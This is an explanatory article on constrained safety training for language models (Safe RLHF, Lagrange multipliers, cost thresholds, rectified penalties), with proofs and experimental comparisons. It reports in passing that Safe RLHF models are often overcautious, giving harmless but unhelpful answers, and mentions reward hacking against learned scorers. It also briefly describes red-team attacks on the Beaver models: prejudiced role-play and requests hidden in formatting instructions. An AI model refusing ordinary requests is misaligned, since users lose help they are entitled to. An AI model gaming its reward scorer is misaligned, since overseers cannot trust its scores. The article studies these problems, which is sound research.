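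Another of the six methods sets the multiplier λ with a PID controller. The controller responds to the current violation and its rate of change as well as the accumulated total, so it can start lowering λ before the cost reaches the limit. This version met the limits consistently and most often beat the other methods. Both methods build on PPO, so the result suggests that the rule for updating λ causes much of the trouble. The size of the effect may differ for language models, because the game agents start from scratch and can incur costs throughout an episode of 2,100 steps, while Safe RLHF starts from a capable model and scores each answer once.

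### Putting a cap on λ

Besides reducing efficiency, the swings can make the model collapse. *Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that this could happen with plain multiplier updates when it applied the method to models that read images as well as text. It added a "budget bound" that keeps λ between zero and a chosen maximum. Its update rule also changes λ by addition, without the logarithm, so λ can reach exactly zero.

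The paper describes several phases of training. The starting model exceeds the cost limit, so the Lagrange multiplier λ quickly climbs to its cap. It stays there for a while, and the strong penalty gradually makes unsafe answers rarer. Then λ, reward and cost oscillate, with cost staying near the limit. Finally, reward and cost level off and λ falls to zero.

While λ is at the cap, the method is the same as training with a fixed weight on the cost. If λ ends at zero, the cost limit no longer influences the policy. If optimizing for helpfulness still made answers more harmful at that point, the cost would rise again, and so would λ. So either the two goals had stopped conflicting on the training prompts, or the run ended before the cost rose again.

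Ji and colleagues also varied the starting value of λ on Qwen2-VL-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. When they kept λ fixed at that value, the results depended heavily on it, and in extreme cases the model produced gibberish. When they let λ adjust during training, the model won about 70% of comparisons on both helpfulness and safety, with only small differences between starting values. This is good evidence that adjusting λ removes the need to choose its starting value carefully, although GPT-4o judged the comparisons.

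A cap is harmless only if it is high enough. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, state the condition: if some policy is strictly below every limit, restricting the multipliers to a bounded set leaves the problem unchanged, provided the set contains an optimal multiplier. A rough value for a sufficient cap follows from the Lagrangian. At λ\*, no policy has a higher Lagrangian value than F(π\*), where π\* is the best allowed policy. So if a known policy π₀ has an average cost s points below the limit, then F(π₀) + λ\*s ≤ F(π\*), and

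$$\lambda^* \le \frac{F(\pi^*) - F(\pi_0)}{s}.$$

If the average reward of π\* is at most 10 points higher than that of π₀, and the average cost of π₀ is 2 points below the limit, then λ\* is at most 10/2 = 5, so a cap of 5 on λ is high enough. If the cap is below λ\*, training can settle with the average cost above the limit.

Liu and colleagues prove that a method of this kind converges if the objective is strongly concave in the multiplier λ. The ordinary Lagrangian is linear in λ, so the proof doesn't cover it. When they ran the method on a 70-million-parameter language model with Safe RLHF data, the combined objective fell during training. That objective includes the multiplier, so the decrease doesn't show whether the model met the limit.

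### A fixed penalty instead of an adjustable price

Pandit and colleagues remove the multiplier update altogether. Their method, Certifiable Safe RLHF, keeps λ fixed and penalises only the part of the average cost that exceeds the limit:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[r] - \lambda \max\big(0,\, \mathbb{E}[c] - \tau\big).$$

In training, they compute the average cost of each small batch. If it is above the limit, the policy gets a push towards lower cost with weight λ, and otherwise it trains on reward alone. (The final loss in the paper's appendix adds the cost term with the wrong sign, but the gradient formula in the main text is correct.)

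Assuming that rewards lie between −R and R, they prove that the best policy under this objective, π̂, has an expected reward at least as high as that of the best allowed policy, π\*. They also prove that, under the same assumption, the average cost of π̂ exceeds the limit by at most ε if λ ≥ R/ε.

The proof is short. Let v = max(0, E[c] − τ) be the violation of π̂. Since π̂ is optimal and π\* pays no penalty,

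$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[r] - \lambda v \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r].$$

This gives the claim about reward at once, because λv can't be negative. (The extra reward is no bonus, since π̂ can earn it only by breaking the limit.) Rearranging gives λv ≤ E_π̂[r] − E_π\*[r]. Two rewards between −R and R can differ by as much as 2R, so

$$v \le \frac{2R}{\lambda}.$$

The condition should therefore be λ ≥ 2R/ε, twice the published value. The published proof has R instead of 2R because it relies on the unstated assumption that the best allowed policy has a nonnegative expected reward.

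A counterexample shows that the factor matters. Let R = 1 and τ = 0, and suppose a model chooses between an answer with reward −1 and cost 0 and another with reward 1 and cost 0.15. For ε = 0.1, the published condition gives λ = 10. The penalty on the second answer is then 1.5, less than its 2-point advantage in reward, so the best policy always chooses it and exceeds the limit by 0.15, which is more than ε. With λ = 20, the penalty is 3, and the policy stays within the limit.

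Pandit and colleagues add a KL penalty after the theorem. The same argument works with F in place of expected reward, and the violation is then at most the gap between the highest F of any policy and F(π\*), divided by λ.

The bound is very weak at the λ = 20 they use in training, where it allows a violation of R/10. Their settings appear to clip reward scores at 50, which would allow a violation of 5, even though their cost is a probability between 0 and 1. They acknowledge that they choose a moderate λ without using R, so the theorem doesn't certify the models they trained.

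#### Can the Lagrangian method give the same guarantee?

Pandit and colleagues argue that Lagrangian methods guarantee the limit only for an average over many versions of the policy, and that nobody can usefully average the parameters of a large model. This objection is fair when there is no KL penalty. In the example with two answers, every policy scores the same when the Lagrange multiplier is at its correct value of 0.5, so training may alternate between always answering and always refusing and meet the limit only on average.

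The KL penalty breaks the tie. A policy is a set of probabilities over answers, and expected reward and expected cost are linear in those probabilities. The KL divergence is strictly convex in them, so F is strictly concave. If some policy is strictly below the limit, a standard theorem of convex optimisation (strong duality) says that there is a price λ\* ≥ 0 for which

$$\max_{\pi}\big[F(\pi) - \lambda^*(\mathbb{E}[c] - \tau)\big] = F(\pi^*).$$

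The best allowed policy π\* reaches this maximum, because its average cost is at most τ and the subtracted term can't be positive. No other policy does, because a strictly concave function has only one maximiser. Training with the fixed multiplier λ\* therefore gives the best allowed policy without violating the cost limit or needing any averaging, so the claim by Pandit and colleagues is wrong for the KL-regularised problem they train on.

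The rectified penalty has an advantage that the theorem understates. It works with any λ ≥ λ\*, while the Lagrangian method needs exactly λ\*. For any such λ, the penalty λ max(0, E[c] − τ) is at least λ\*(E[c] − τ), whether or not the policy breaks the limit. No policy can therefore score above F(π\*), which is the score of π\* itself. So with a large enough weight, the violation is zero, not just small.

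Both results apply to exact optimisation over all possible policies. A neural network can represent only some of these policies, and PPO may not find the best one. In both results, the constraint limits only the average of a learned cost.

The rectified penalty can also cause oscillation. In the example with two answers and λ = 20, a policy just below the limit gains 1 point of reward per unit of extra probability of answering, while a policy just above it has a net loss of 39. The method has no delayed multiplier, but the penalty's gradient jumps from zero to a large value at the limit. With small batches, chance also affects when the penalty applies. Their settings list four prompts at a time per processor, and some batches will exceed the limit even when the policy's true average is below it. In practice, the penalty is therefore stricter than the formula suggests.

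#### Does the fixed penalty work better?

Pandit and colleagues compared the two training objectives using their own classifier and the original cost model. They also had human judges rate the answers to prompts from their own collection and from JailbreakBench.

| Cost model | Objective | Own prompts: safe | JailbreakBench: safe | JailbreakBench: safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Lagrangian | 64.0% | 57.0% | 47.0% |
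| Original | Fixed penalty | 70.3% | 67.5% | 62.5% |
| Classifier | Lagrangian | 75.3% | 71.0% | 64.5% |
| Classifier | Fixed penalty | 93.6% | 91.5% | 85.5% |

The fixed penalty did better in every comparison, and its advantage was larger with the classifier. But the weight of 20 may explain much of this. The classifier's scores span at most one point, while the original cost scores can differ by several, so the same λ has much less effect with the classifier. A multiplier that starts near 1, as in the original settings, might never have reached a similar value. The fixed-penalty runs also don't divide by 1 + λ or include the KL penalty in the cost, which changes both the size and direction of the updates.

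The listed thresholds of −0.4 and −0.5 are also doubtful, because no policy could meet them with a cost between 0 and 1. If they were correct as written, the penalty would never switch off, and the method would be the same as the fixed-weight baseline with ν = 20. It seems more likely that the sign convention is reversed and the actual limits are 0.4 and 0.5.

A further experiment with different weights also suggests that the amount of pressure matters. With an adjustable λ between 3 and 10, many answers to jailbreak prompts stayed above the threshold. With λ fixed at 30, all answers fell below it, but many, including safe and potentially useful ones, lost much of their reward. Pandit and colleagues chose their final weight by trying several values, the kind of manual search that the Lagrangian method was meant to replace.

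## What did the first Safe RLHF experiments find?

Dai and colleagues found that the share of harmful answers on their evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45% after three rounds of training. Human judges also found the final model much more helpful than Alpaca-7B, the starting model. Each round added new prompts and labels, so it's hard to tell how much the constraint contributed to these improvements.

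### Three rounds of training

Alpaca-7B is LLaMA-7B fine-tuned on 52,000 instructions and answers. Dai and colleagues chose it because it was a manageable size and could already hold a basic conversation. It also gave both harmful and harmless answers, sometimes to the same prompt, so any improvement would be easy to see.

The three rounds of labelling and training produced the models Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3. Each round used the previous round's model as its reference. The KL penalty in round three therefore measured drift from Beaver-v2, so the policy could end up much further from Alpaca-7B than one round with the same penalty would have allowed.

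| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that wrote the answers | Alpaca-7B | Beaver-v1 | Beaver-v2 |
| Prompts unrelated to safety | 1,448 | 1,480 | 1,501 |
| Safety prompts, already solved | 379 | 1,449 | 2,471 |
| Safety prompts, not yet solved | 3,491 | 1,500 | 942 |
| Red-team prompts | 0 | 464 | 636 |
| Pairs with two safe answers | 12,811 | 18,786 | 27,639 |
| Pairs with one safe answer | 4,837 | 5,398 | 3,688 |
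| Pairs with two unsafe answers | 13,687 | 6,339 | 1,973 |

About 51% of the answers were unsafe in round one, 30% in round two and 11% in round three, counting each answer once for every pair it appears in. Part of this drop comes from the choice of prompts, because the later rounds contain many more prompts that the model had already solved.

The red-team prompts came from the researchers' own attacks on Beaver-v1 and Beaver-v2. Some attacks led the model to give a refusal that contained harmful advice. Others asked it to play a prejudiced character, or to explain the advantages of something harmful, such as restricting access to education. Others hid the request inside instructions about format. For example, Beaver-v1 agreed to write a Python program that used race to decide whether someone was a good government official. Beaver-v3 refused that request and the other published examples.

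### How much better was the third model?

The researchers wrote some of the evaluation prompts to cover the 14 categories of harm, took others from public datasets that they had kept out of training, and added 10% of the prompts from each red-teaming campaign. Those campaigns targeted the first two Beaver models, so the set contains no attacks designed for Beaver-v3.

GPT-4 and human evaluators compared answers from two models at a time, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Dai and colleagues turned the results into Elo scores, which are used in chess to predict how often one player will beat another. They set Alpaca-7B's score at 1000. The last column below converts each gain into a win rate using the usual Elo scale, on which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning.

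| Quality | Judge | Gain of Beaver-v3 over Alpaca-7B | Implied win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | GPT-4 | +244.91 | 80% |
| Helpfulness | Human | +363.86 | 89% |
| Harmlessness | GPT-4 | +268.31 | 82% |
| Harmlessness | Human | +237.98 | 80% |

Dai and colleagues call the two sets of ratings almost consistent. The direction of change is the same in both, but the helpfulness gain is about 119 points larger in the human ratings than in GPT-4's.

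The harm rates come from a separate count, in which the project's crowdworkers labelled each model's answers as safe or harmful. They presumably used the same 14 harm categories as the training data, so the count reflects the team's own definition of harm.

The rounds also seem to have had different effects. When the researchers scored all four models with the unified reward and cost models, Alpaca-7B's answers fell almost evenly on either side of zero cost. The first two rounds mainly lowered the cost, and the third raised the reward while most answers stayed harmless. Dai and colleagues credit the adjustable multiplier. But they trained the unified reward and cost models on labels from the same project, so this evidence isn't independent of the training.

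#### Helpful answers to harmful questions

The helpfulness scores are harder to interpret than the harm rates. In *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024) point out that the Safe RLHF study judged helpfulness and harmlessness on the same red-team prompts, which they argue can make a safe model look more helpful than it is. In their early experiments, Beaver-v2 got higher helpfulness ratings than they thought it deserved. They therefore measured helpfulness on 129 ordinary prompts from another benchmark and kept the Safe RLHF study's 83 red-team prompts for harmlessness. They also report that Safe RLHF models are frequently too cautious, giving harmless but unhelpful answers.

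The instructions to GPT-4 further blur the distinction between helpfulness and harmlessness. Under the harmlessness instructions, a response that meets the 14 categories should also offer more helpful information. The helpfulness instructions reward politeness and accuracy, whereas the training-data annotators ignored correctness when they ranked helpfulness. A polite, detailed refusal could therefore score well on both scales.

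PKU-Alignment's *Beaver Model Card* includes sample answers from Alpaca-7B and three versions of Beaver. Asked how to launder money, Alpaca-7B described several methods, while all three Beavers refused. The refusals in these samples generally get longer from Beaver-v1 to Beaver-v3 and add legal background or suggestions. One answer from Beaver-v2 directs the user to "our article on the top 10 side businesses", which presumably doesn't exist. Explaining the law is useful to someone who asks about money laundering, but we can't infer much from it about how well the model would help with ordinary tasks, such as writing a cover letter.

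### The comparison with fixed weights

To test the adjustable multiplier, Dai and colleagues trained models on r − νc with the weight ν fixed at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. GPT-4 compared each model with Alpaca-7B. Weights of 0.5 and below pushed helpfulness too far at the expense of harmlessness, and weights of 5 and above did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 balanced the two better but still produced smaller improvements than Safe RLHF.

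They also plotted λ and the moving average of cost over roughly 300 steps of round one, when the limit was zero and λ started at 1. λ fell once the average cost met the limit. The plot's axes run up to 6 for λ and down to −6 for cost, which suggests that λ first climbed to several times its starting value and that the cost then fell far below the limit. Such an overshoot would fit λ's delayed response to changes in cost.

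With perfect training and the same KL penalty, the right fixed weight gives the same policy as Safe RLHF. So if Safe RLHF did better than every possible fixed weight, the difference must come from how the training ran.

One possibility is that the best weight, perhaps 3, was between two of the values Dai and colleagues tried. The KL penalty may also have differed, because its effective strength in Safe RLHF depends on λ. Or it may help to weight harm heavily at first and lightly later. A new run that replayed the recorded values of λ regardless of the cost would test this last idea, but they report no such run.

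Chance could account for some of the gap too. If GPT-4 judged these models on the 83 prompts that Wachi and colleagues mention, a win rate of 70% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. Dai and colleagues don't report repeated training runs. (The harm rates must rest on a larger set of labels, since two harmful answers out of 83 would be 2.41%, not 2.45%.)

The comparison is therefore decent evidence that an adjustable multiplier can find a good balance without a search over fixed weights. It's weaker evidence that the multiplier reaches results no fixed weight could match. Replacing the cost model with a safety classifier and training on a single overall preference were also tested, and both improved harmlessness much less than Safe RLHF did.

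### What the design cannot separate

The fixed-weight comparison covers only one round, while the main results come after three. Over those rounds, the researchers changed the prompts, collected new labels and trained new scorers. They also tightened the cost limit after round one, quadrupled the step size for λ and reduced the weight on the original Alpaca examples. That last change let the policy optimize the learned scores more freely, so it could explain part of the later gains.

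A baseline with ordinary RLHF or a fixed weight, run for three rounds with its own red-teaming, would have shown how much the constraint contributed, but it would have been expensive. Each round of Safe RLHF took about two weeks of annotation and a week of quality control, followed by 10 to 20 hours of training. Annotation cost about $70,000 in total, and the training equipment cost about $120,000.

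As an easier control, Dai and colleagues could have used the unified reward and cost models, which had learned from all three rounds of data, to train Alpaca-7B in a single round, once with the adjustable multiplier and once with a fixed weight. They explain that they didn't train a model this way because the data arrives round by round, and red-teaming requires the intermediate models. This is a good reason to collect data in rounds, but they could still have done a single run once they had all the data.

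Dai and colleagues chose each published model by comparing checkpoints from its training run, using the unified scorers and a small human evaluation. They looked for a checkpoint with enough training but no sign of over-optimisation. They chose the baselines the same way, which keeps the comparisons fair. They say that continued training against the same two scorers can easily lead to reward hacking. Because people also chose when to stop, the good results for Beaver-v3 don't show that the constraint prevents reward hacking.

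It is also unclear how far the 2.45% harm rate carries over to other attacks. Pandit and colleagues later trained a policy with the original cost model and the Lagrangian method, and only 57% of its answers on JailbreakBench were safe. Their training differed from Beaver-v3's in other ways, so the result doesn't test Beaver-v3 directly, but it is a reason not to treat 2.45% as a general harm rate.

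These figures also can't be used to judge present assistants. The Beavers have 7 billion parameters and are based on the first generation of LLaMA, which was already dated when the paper appeared. Dai and colleagues acknowledge this and say they lacked a large, high-quality set of example answers. They trained the models only on single questions and answers, so the experiments don't cover a user who works towards a harmful request over several turns.

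### Why later papers still use these models

Dai and colleagues released the code for their method and the baselines, along with the preference data from all three rounds and the evaluation data. The weights of the three Beavers are also public. The third-round reward and cost models are available under a non-commercial licence on the pages for *Beaver's Reward Model* and *Beaver's Cost Model*. A researcher with a new method can start from the same model and data and compare the result with a finished Beaver, without paying for annotation.

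*Safer-Instruct* (2023), a paper on generating preference data automatically, used the official Beaver as a baseline a month after the Safe RLHF paper appeared. Wachi and colleagues compare their method with all three versions of Beaver. They consider Beaver-v1 the fair comparison, since Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3 had more and better data than their own models. *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization* (2024) uses Beaver as a benchmark for the resources needed for training, and reports comparable harmlessness from a single round of supervised training on 30,000 examples, without red-teaming.

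More recent papers also use the Beaver models to grade answers. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) scores its models with the unified reward and cost models. It also gives the original GPT-4 judge instructions to GPT-5.1, so its win rates are not directly comparable with the 2023 ones. *Trust Your Guide Only When Certain* (2026) uses Beaver-7B as a judge because it is cheap to run and, unlike a commercial model, can't change without notice. The paper checks the judge against human labels on 100 answers and reports high agreement. With a sample that small, even an agreement rate of 85% would have a margin of error of about seven points either way.

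A fixed judge makes results easier to reproduce, but it also repeats the same mistakes. The unified cost model mislabeled the safety of about one in seven answers in its own test data, and it was trained mostly on answers from Alpaca-7B and models derived from it. Newer models write differently, so its error rate on their answers could be higher. A policy trained on the Safe RLHF data may also learn some of the judge's errors, and the judge would score those errors favorably.

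## How is the cost threshold chosen, and what does its number mean?

Dai and colleagues set the cost threshold τ to 0 in the first round of Safe RLHF and to −3 in the second and third. They say the threshold is meant to control the probability of harmful answers, but they don't explain why they chose these values or what harm rate −3 should produce. That rate would be hard to give because cost has no natural unit. Cost is the output of a trained model, and training that model differently changes its scale.

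### What does a cost of −3 mean?

A single answer's cost, c, is roughly the logarithm of the odds (the logit) that an annotator would label the answer unsafe, because the label terms in the cost model's loss use σ(c) as the probability of that label. A cost of 0 means a 50% chance, a cost of −3 means a chance of 1/(1 + e³), or about 4.7%, and a cost of 3 means about 95.3%.

Real harm rates may not match these figures, because the same scores also have to fit the harmlessness rankings. Dai and colleagues report how often the cost model predicts the label correctly, but not how often answers with a cost of about −3 are unsafe.

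An average cost of −3 is even harder to interpret. If every answer has a cost of −3, the modelled harm rate is 4.7%. If 80% of answers have a cost of −5 and 20% have a cost of 5, the average is still −3, but the modelled harm rate is about 20%. The logistic curve bends upwards for negative costs, so spreading the costs out usually raises the rate. The lowest modelled harm rate possible with an average of −3 is 4.7%, as long as no answer has a cost above about 18.

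Costs can vary widely between a model's answers. Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with a cost limit of 0. Their method, C-DPO, alternates between training on preference pairs and updating λ. On 2,000 test prompts, with five answers to each, the selected model's average cost was −0.58, with a spread of 16.70. If that spread is a standard deviation and the costs follow a bell curve, about 49% of the answers have costs above zero, so the cost model would classify them as harmful even though the average meets the limit. One of the model's published sample answers explains how to scout a smuggling route.

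### Other ways to state the limit

Safe RLHF measures cost from the boundary between safe and unsafe labels. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, measure it from the reference model instead. They require the trained policy to beat the reference model by a margin b:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c] \le \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[c] - b.$$

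Requiring the average cost to be at least a margin b below the reference model's is the same as setting an ordinary limit of τ = E_ref[c] − b, but it doesn't require a score of zero to mean anything. If the cost model adds an arbitrary constant f(x) to every score for prompt x, both averages shift by the same amount and the constraint stays the same. A margin therefore suits a cost model trained only on rankings.

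A margin still depends on the scale of the costs, so if they all double, b has to double too. The margin also doesn't set an absolute standard of safety, since a two-point improvement may leave one starting model quite safe and another very harmful.

With a classifier such as the one Pandit and colleagues use, the cost is a probability of harm between 0 and 1. The average cost is then a predicted harm rate, which is much easier to interpret if the classifier's probabilities are accurate. If their listed thresholds are read as 0.4 and 0.5, they would allow predicted harm rates of 40% and 50%.

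*L3Ms* (Dhillon, Shi and colleagues, 2024) points out that a limit on how often answers fall short of a standard can be written as a limit on an average. If a harmful answer has a cost of 1 and any other answer has a cost of 0, the average cost is the harm rate, and a τ of 0.02 allows 2% of answers to be harmful.

Safe reinforcement learning often uses a cumulative budget, which limits the expected total cost over all of an agent's steps, sometimes with later steps discounted. For a language model, each step is a token. Safe RLHF assigns a cost only at the last token, so the total is the score of the finished answer.

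If every token had its own cost, an answer's total cost would depend on its length. At 0.02 per token, a 100-token answer would have a total cost of 2, and an equally harmful 400-token answer would have a total cost of 8. A threshold of 5 would rule out only the longer one.

### Changing the cost model changes the limit

If one cost model gives every answer twice the score that another does, both produce the same rankings and safety labels. But a limit of −3 on the larger scale is only as strict as −1.5 on the smaller one, so a developer who switches models and keeps the same τ unintentionally changes the requirement.

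Ordinary training settings can change the scale of the cost model's scores. Dai and colleagues retrained the cost model in each round and penalised large scores only from round two. Without the penalty, a model that can fit all the labels can keep lowering its loss by moving scores further from zero, so their size depends partly on how long training lasts. The penalty makes the loss lowest at finite scores, which are about −3.4 for the safe answer and 3.4 for the unsafe one in a pair with one of each.

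On that scale, an average of −3 is demanding, because even a plainly safe answer may score only slightly lower. On the first-round scale, the same average may be much easier to reach. Liu and colleagues scored Beaver-v1 with the project's version 1.0 cost model, and its average was −11.64. A real network won't reach the best score for every pair, so these figures are only a guide. Still, the change of τ from 0 to −3 doesn't show by itself how much stricter the training became.

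New labels can move the boundary as well, because each round's answers came from a different model. A developer could check whether τ still means the same thing after retraining by scoring the same set of labelled answers with both the old and new cost models.

### Limits that are too strict or too loose

A limit is feasible if some policy can meet it. Strong duality also needs a policy strictly below the limit. Huang and colleagues assume that such a policy exists. So do Liu and colleagues, who argue that developers usually know of one and can relax the limit if necessary. (Their written condition has a sign error and would accept a policy slightly above the limit.)

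The earlier model can only refuse, at a cost of −1, or answer, at a cost of 1. If the limit is −2, even a policy that always refuses exceeds it by one point, so λ keeps rising with every update. With the third-round settings of Safe RLHF, a constant violation of one point would take λ from 1 to past 100 in 27 updates. The reward would then have less than 1% of the weight in the combined loss, so training would have almost stopped rewarding helpfulness. A cap on λ prevents this growth, but the policy still can't meet the limit.

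A simple way to test whether the limit τ is feasible is to write refusals to the training prompts and score them with the cost model. If their average score is below τ, the limit is feasible. The scores need checking because the cost model may rate some refusals as unsafe, as Pandit and colleagues found.

If a limit is so loose that the most helpful policy already meets it, the right λ is zero and the constraint does nothing. But training for helpfulness often makes a model more harmful, so even a limit equal to the starting model's average cost may matter. In the experiments of Huang and colleagues, λ had to be about 0.35 to keep the average cost where it started. They predicted that with λ = 0.1, the average cost would rise by 1.42 points.

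### The choice of prompts

The limit applies to an average over the training prompts, so its strictness also depends on how many of them are dangerous. Let p be the share of hard prompts, and suppose that answers to the easy ones cost −4 on average. To meet a limit of −3, the average cost on hard prompts must be at most

$$\frac{-3 + 4(1-p)}{p}.$$

If every prompt is hard, this gives −3. If only 5% are hard, it gives 16, so the policy could answer nearly all of the hard prompts harmfully and still meet the limit.

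Dai and colleagues kept τ at −3 in rounds two and three but changed the prompts. Unsolved safety prompts and red-team prompts made up about 40% of the set in round two and 28% in round three. Suppose those were the hard prompts and answers to the rest had an average cost of −4. Answers to the hard prompts could then average about −1.5 in round two and −0.5 in round three and still meet the limit. A single answer with those costs would have a modelled chance of being harmful of 18% and 38%, respectively. The −4 is an assumption, but for any easy-prompt average below −3, having fewer hard prompts raises the average cost allowed on them.

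The same problem arises after training. Most requests to a general assistant are probably harmless, so its average cost in ordinary use could be far below τ even if it answers dangerous requests poorly. A developer should therefore report the prompt mix with τ, and preferably also the average cost on hard prompts alone.

### What happens when researchers vary the limit?

Huang and colleagues tested eight margins on Alpaca-7B, using the version 1.0 reward and cost models from the Safe RLHF project. They sampled 128 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and used the scores to predict how much each λ would lower the average cost. Then they trained a model at each λ and measured the result on test prompts.

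| λ | Predicted fall in average cost | Measured fall (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1.42 | −1.48 to −0.90 |
| 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.24 to 1.91 |
| 0.75 | 2.82 | 2.49 to 3.07 |
| 0.90 | 3.47 | 3.61 to 4.14 |
| 1.13 | 4.24 | 3.89 to 4.38 |
| 1.25 | 4.54 | 4.10 to 4.67 |
| 2.00 | 5.39 | 5.00 to 5.39 |

Six of the eight predictions lie within the measured interval, and in the other two cases the trained model did better than predicted. The strictest margin is at the top of its interval, so that model probably fell slightly short. Raising λ also lowers the predicted cost by less at higher values. Going from 0.35 to 0.75 lowers it by 2.73 points, but going from 1.25 to 2 lowers it by only 0.85.

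This is good evidence that developers can reach a chosen average on the cost model's scale. They can't infer the harm rate from it, because the same cost model guided the training and measured the result. In a separate comparison judged by GPT-4, a higher λ still generally made the models safer and less helpful.

Liu and colleagues tried only one limit, zero, but report results for two values of λ. At λ = 0.4, where the multiplier settled, the average reward was 4.26 and the average cost was −0.58. At λ = 1, the reward was 2.90 and the cost was −9.47. If training had found the best policy for each λ, each policy would also be the best one for a limit equal to its own average cost. Moving the limit from about −0.6 to about −9.5 would then lower the average reward by 1.36 points.

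These numbers transfer poorly between the two studies. At λ = 1, the C-DPO experiment reduced average cost by 20 points from the starting model, while Huang and colleagues reduced it by only about 4 points at λ = 1.13. Both groups used version 1.0 scorers from the same project and a KL weight of 0.1, but they started from different models and tested on different prompts.

#### L3Ms

Dhillon and colleagues varied several limits at once with a different method. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B to predict the answers in a set of instructional conversations, while requiring its own answers to meet minimum average scores. Instead of learning λ from past violations, they calculate a weight from the current slack, which is how far the average is inside its limit. With k limits, the weight on limit i is

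$$\hat\lambda_i = \frac{\mu}{k\,\max(s_i,\, \mu^2)},$$

where s_i is the slack and μ is a setting that shrinks during training. With two limits and μ = 0.1, a slack of 2 gives a weight of 0.025, and no slack gives a weight of 5. As μ shrinks, the weight on a limit with room to spare goes to zero, while the weight on one that the model only just meets, or fails to meet, keeps growing. An infeasible limit would therefore cause trouble here too.

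One experiment constrains answer length, which has an obvious unit, the token. Models were trained for ten different length ranges, and each model's average fell within its range. For example, the model limited to 50–75 tokens averaged 64.4, and the one limited to 100–112.5 averaged 104.8. Prediction loss stayed between 0.804 and 0.811, close to the 0.805 from ordinary fine-tuning. Individual answers could still fall outside the range, because the limits applied only to the average.

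They then set minimum scores for helpfulness and harmlessness together, in seven combinations, and their models met both minimums in all seven. A minimum harmlessness score of 4 is the same as a maximum cost of −4. The models they trained with the usual Lagrangian method exceeded the minimums by more than necessary and predicted the task data slightly less well.

| Minimum helpfulness | Minimum harmlessness | Loss, Lagrangian | Loss, L3M |
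|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.822 | 0.818 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.822 | 0.814 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.825 | 0.820 |

The differences are small, and better tuning might remove them, since Dhillon and colleagues say that the Lagrangian method was extremely sensitive to its learning rate. But Beaver-v1 also overshot its limit. It was trained with a limit of 0 and had an average cost of −11.64 in the C-DPO comparison, although the test prompts differed from those in its training. Relaxing τ slightly may change nothing if the training method wasn't stopping near the limit.

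### Starting from a harm rate

Since τ has no fixed meaning, it makes more sense to choose an acceptable harm rate first and then find the τ that produces it:

1. Choose a set of held-out prompts with a known mix of easy and hard requests, and decide what harm rate is acceptable on each kind.
2. Train several policies with different limits, and have people label a sample of each policy's answers as safe or harmful.
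3. Compare each policy's average cost with its harm rate, and set τ to the highest average cost at which the harm rates are acceptable.
4. Repeat the calibration whenever the cost model or the mix of prompts changes, and check the final policy on fresh prompts.

The labels should come from the trained policies' answers, because training changes which answers the model gives and may exploit the cost model's errors. Existing answers from the reference model could give a quick first estimate. The labelling is manageable, since about 450 independently sampled answers are enough to estimate a true harm rate of around 5% to within two percentage points.

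None of these research groups tested the whole procedure. Huang and colleagues showed that training can deliver a requested change in average cost, but they didn't connect that change to a harm rate labelled by people. Dai and colleagues had human-labelled harm rates for Alpaca-7B and all three Beavers, as well as scores from a single cost model on their evaluation prompts. Pairing each model's harm rate with its average score would have given four points on the calibration curve, but they plotted the scores without reporting the averages.

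## What does a limit on average cost fail to prevent, and what can replace it?

Whatever τ a developer chooses, the limit applies only to the average cost. Dai and colleagues adopted it in place of their original limit on every answer. Later methods are meant to restore some of the protection lost in that change. Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO) penalises each harmful answer separately. High-confidence Safe RLHF leaves a margin for sampling error and tests the finished model. Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD) compares the full distribution of costs with the reference model's.

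### How safe answers offset harmful ones

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls the problem safety compensation. In its example, a model's answers to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero even though the second answer is harmful.

A stricter limit can still allow harmful answers, because safe answers offset them in the average. Suppose 90% of a model's answers have a cost of −5 and 10% have a cost of 5. The average is −4, which is within a limit of τ = −3. The harmful answers could each have a cost as high as 15 and the average would still meet the limit. If the safe answers had a cost of −10 instead, the harmful ones could go as high as 60.

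Training on r − λc uses the same λ for every answer, so the harmful answers that remain tend to be the ones the reward model rates as most useful relative to their cost, such as clear instructions for something mildly dangerous.

Peng and colleagues looked for this effect by training Alpaca-7B on three sets of prompts, with five runs on each. On one set, nearly half of the starting model's answers were unsafe, but their average cost was already below the limit, so Safe RLHF had no violation to correct. At the end of training with Safe RLHF, about a third of the answers in each batch of 128 were still unsafe, compared with only a few with RePO. Beaver-v1 is a milder case. Its answers to test prompts had an average cost of −12.50, far below its limit of zero, but 9.4% of them had costs above zero.

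### Penalising each harmful answer

RePO replaces the cost c with max(0, c) before averaging. Costs of −10 and 5 become 0 and 5, so the average is 2.5 and the safe answer no longer hides the harmful one. (Pandit and colleagues apply the same function after averaging, which leaves compensation in place. They consider per-answer enforcement brittle.)

With F(π) again standing for expected reward minus the KL penalty, the strict problem is to maximise F(π) while keeping c(x, y) ≤ 0 for every possible answer. Peng and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to

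$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; F(\pi) - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,c(x,y))\big].$$

Because max(0, c) is never negative, its average can be zero only if the policy never gives an answer with a positive cost. The rest of the proof is the earlier Lagrangian argument, with max(0, c) as the cost and zero as the limit.

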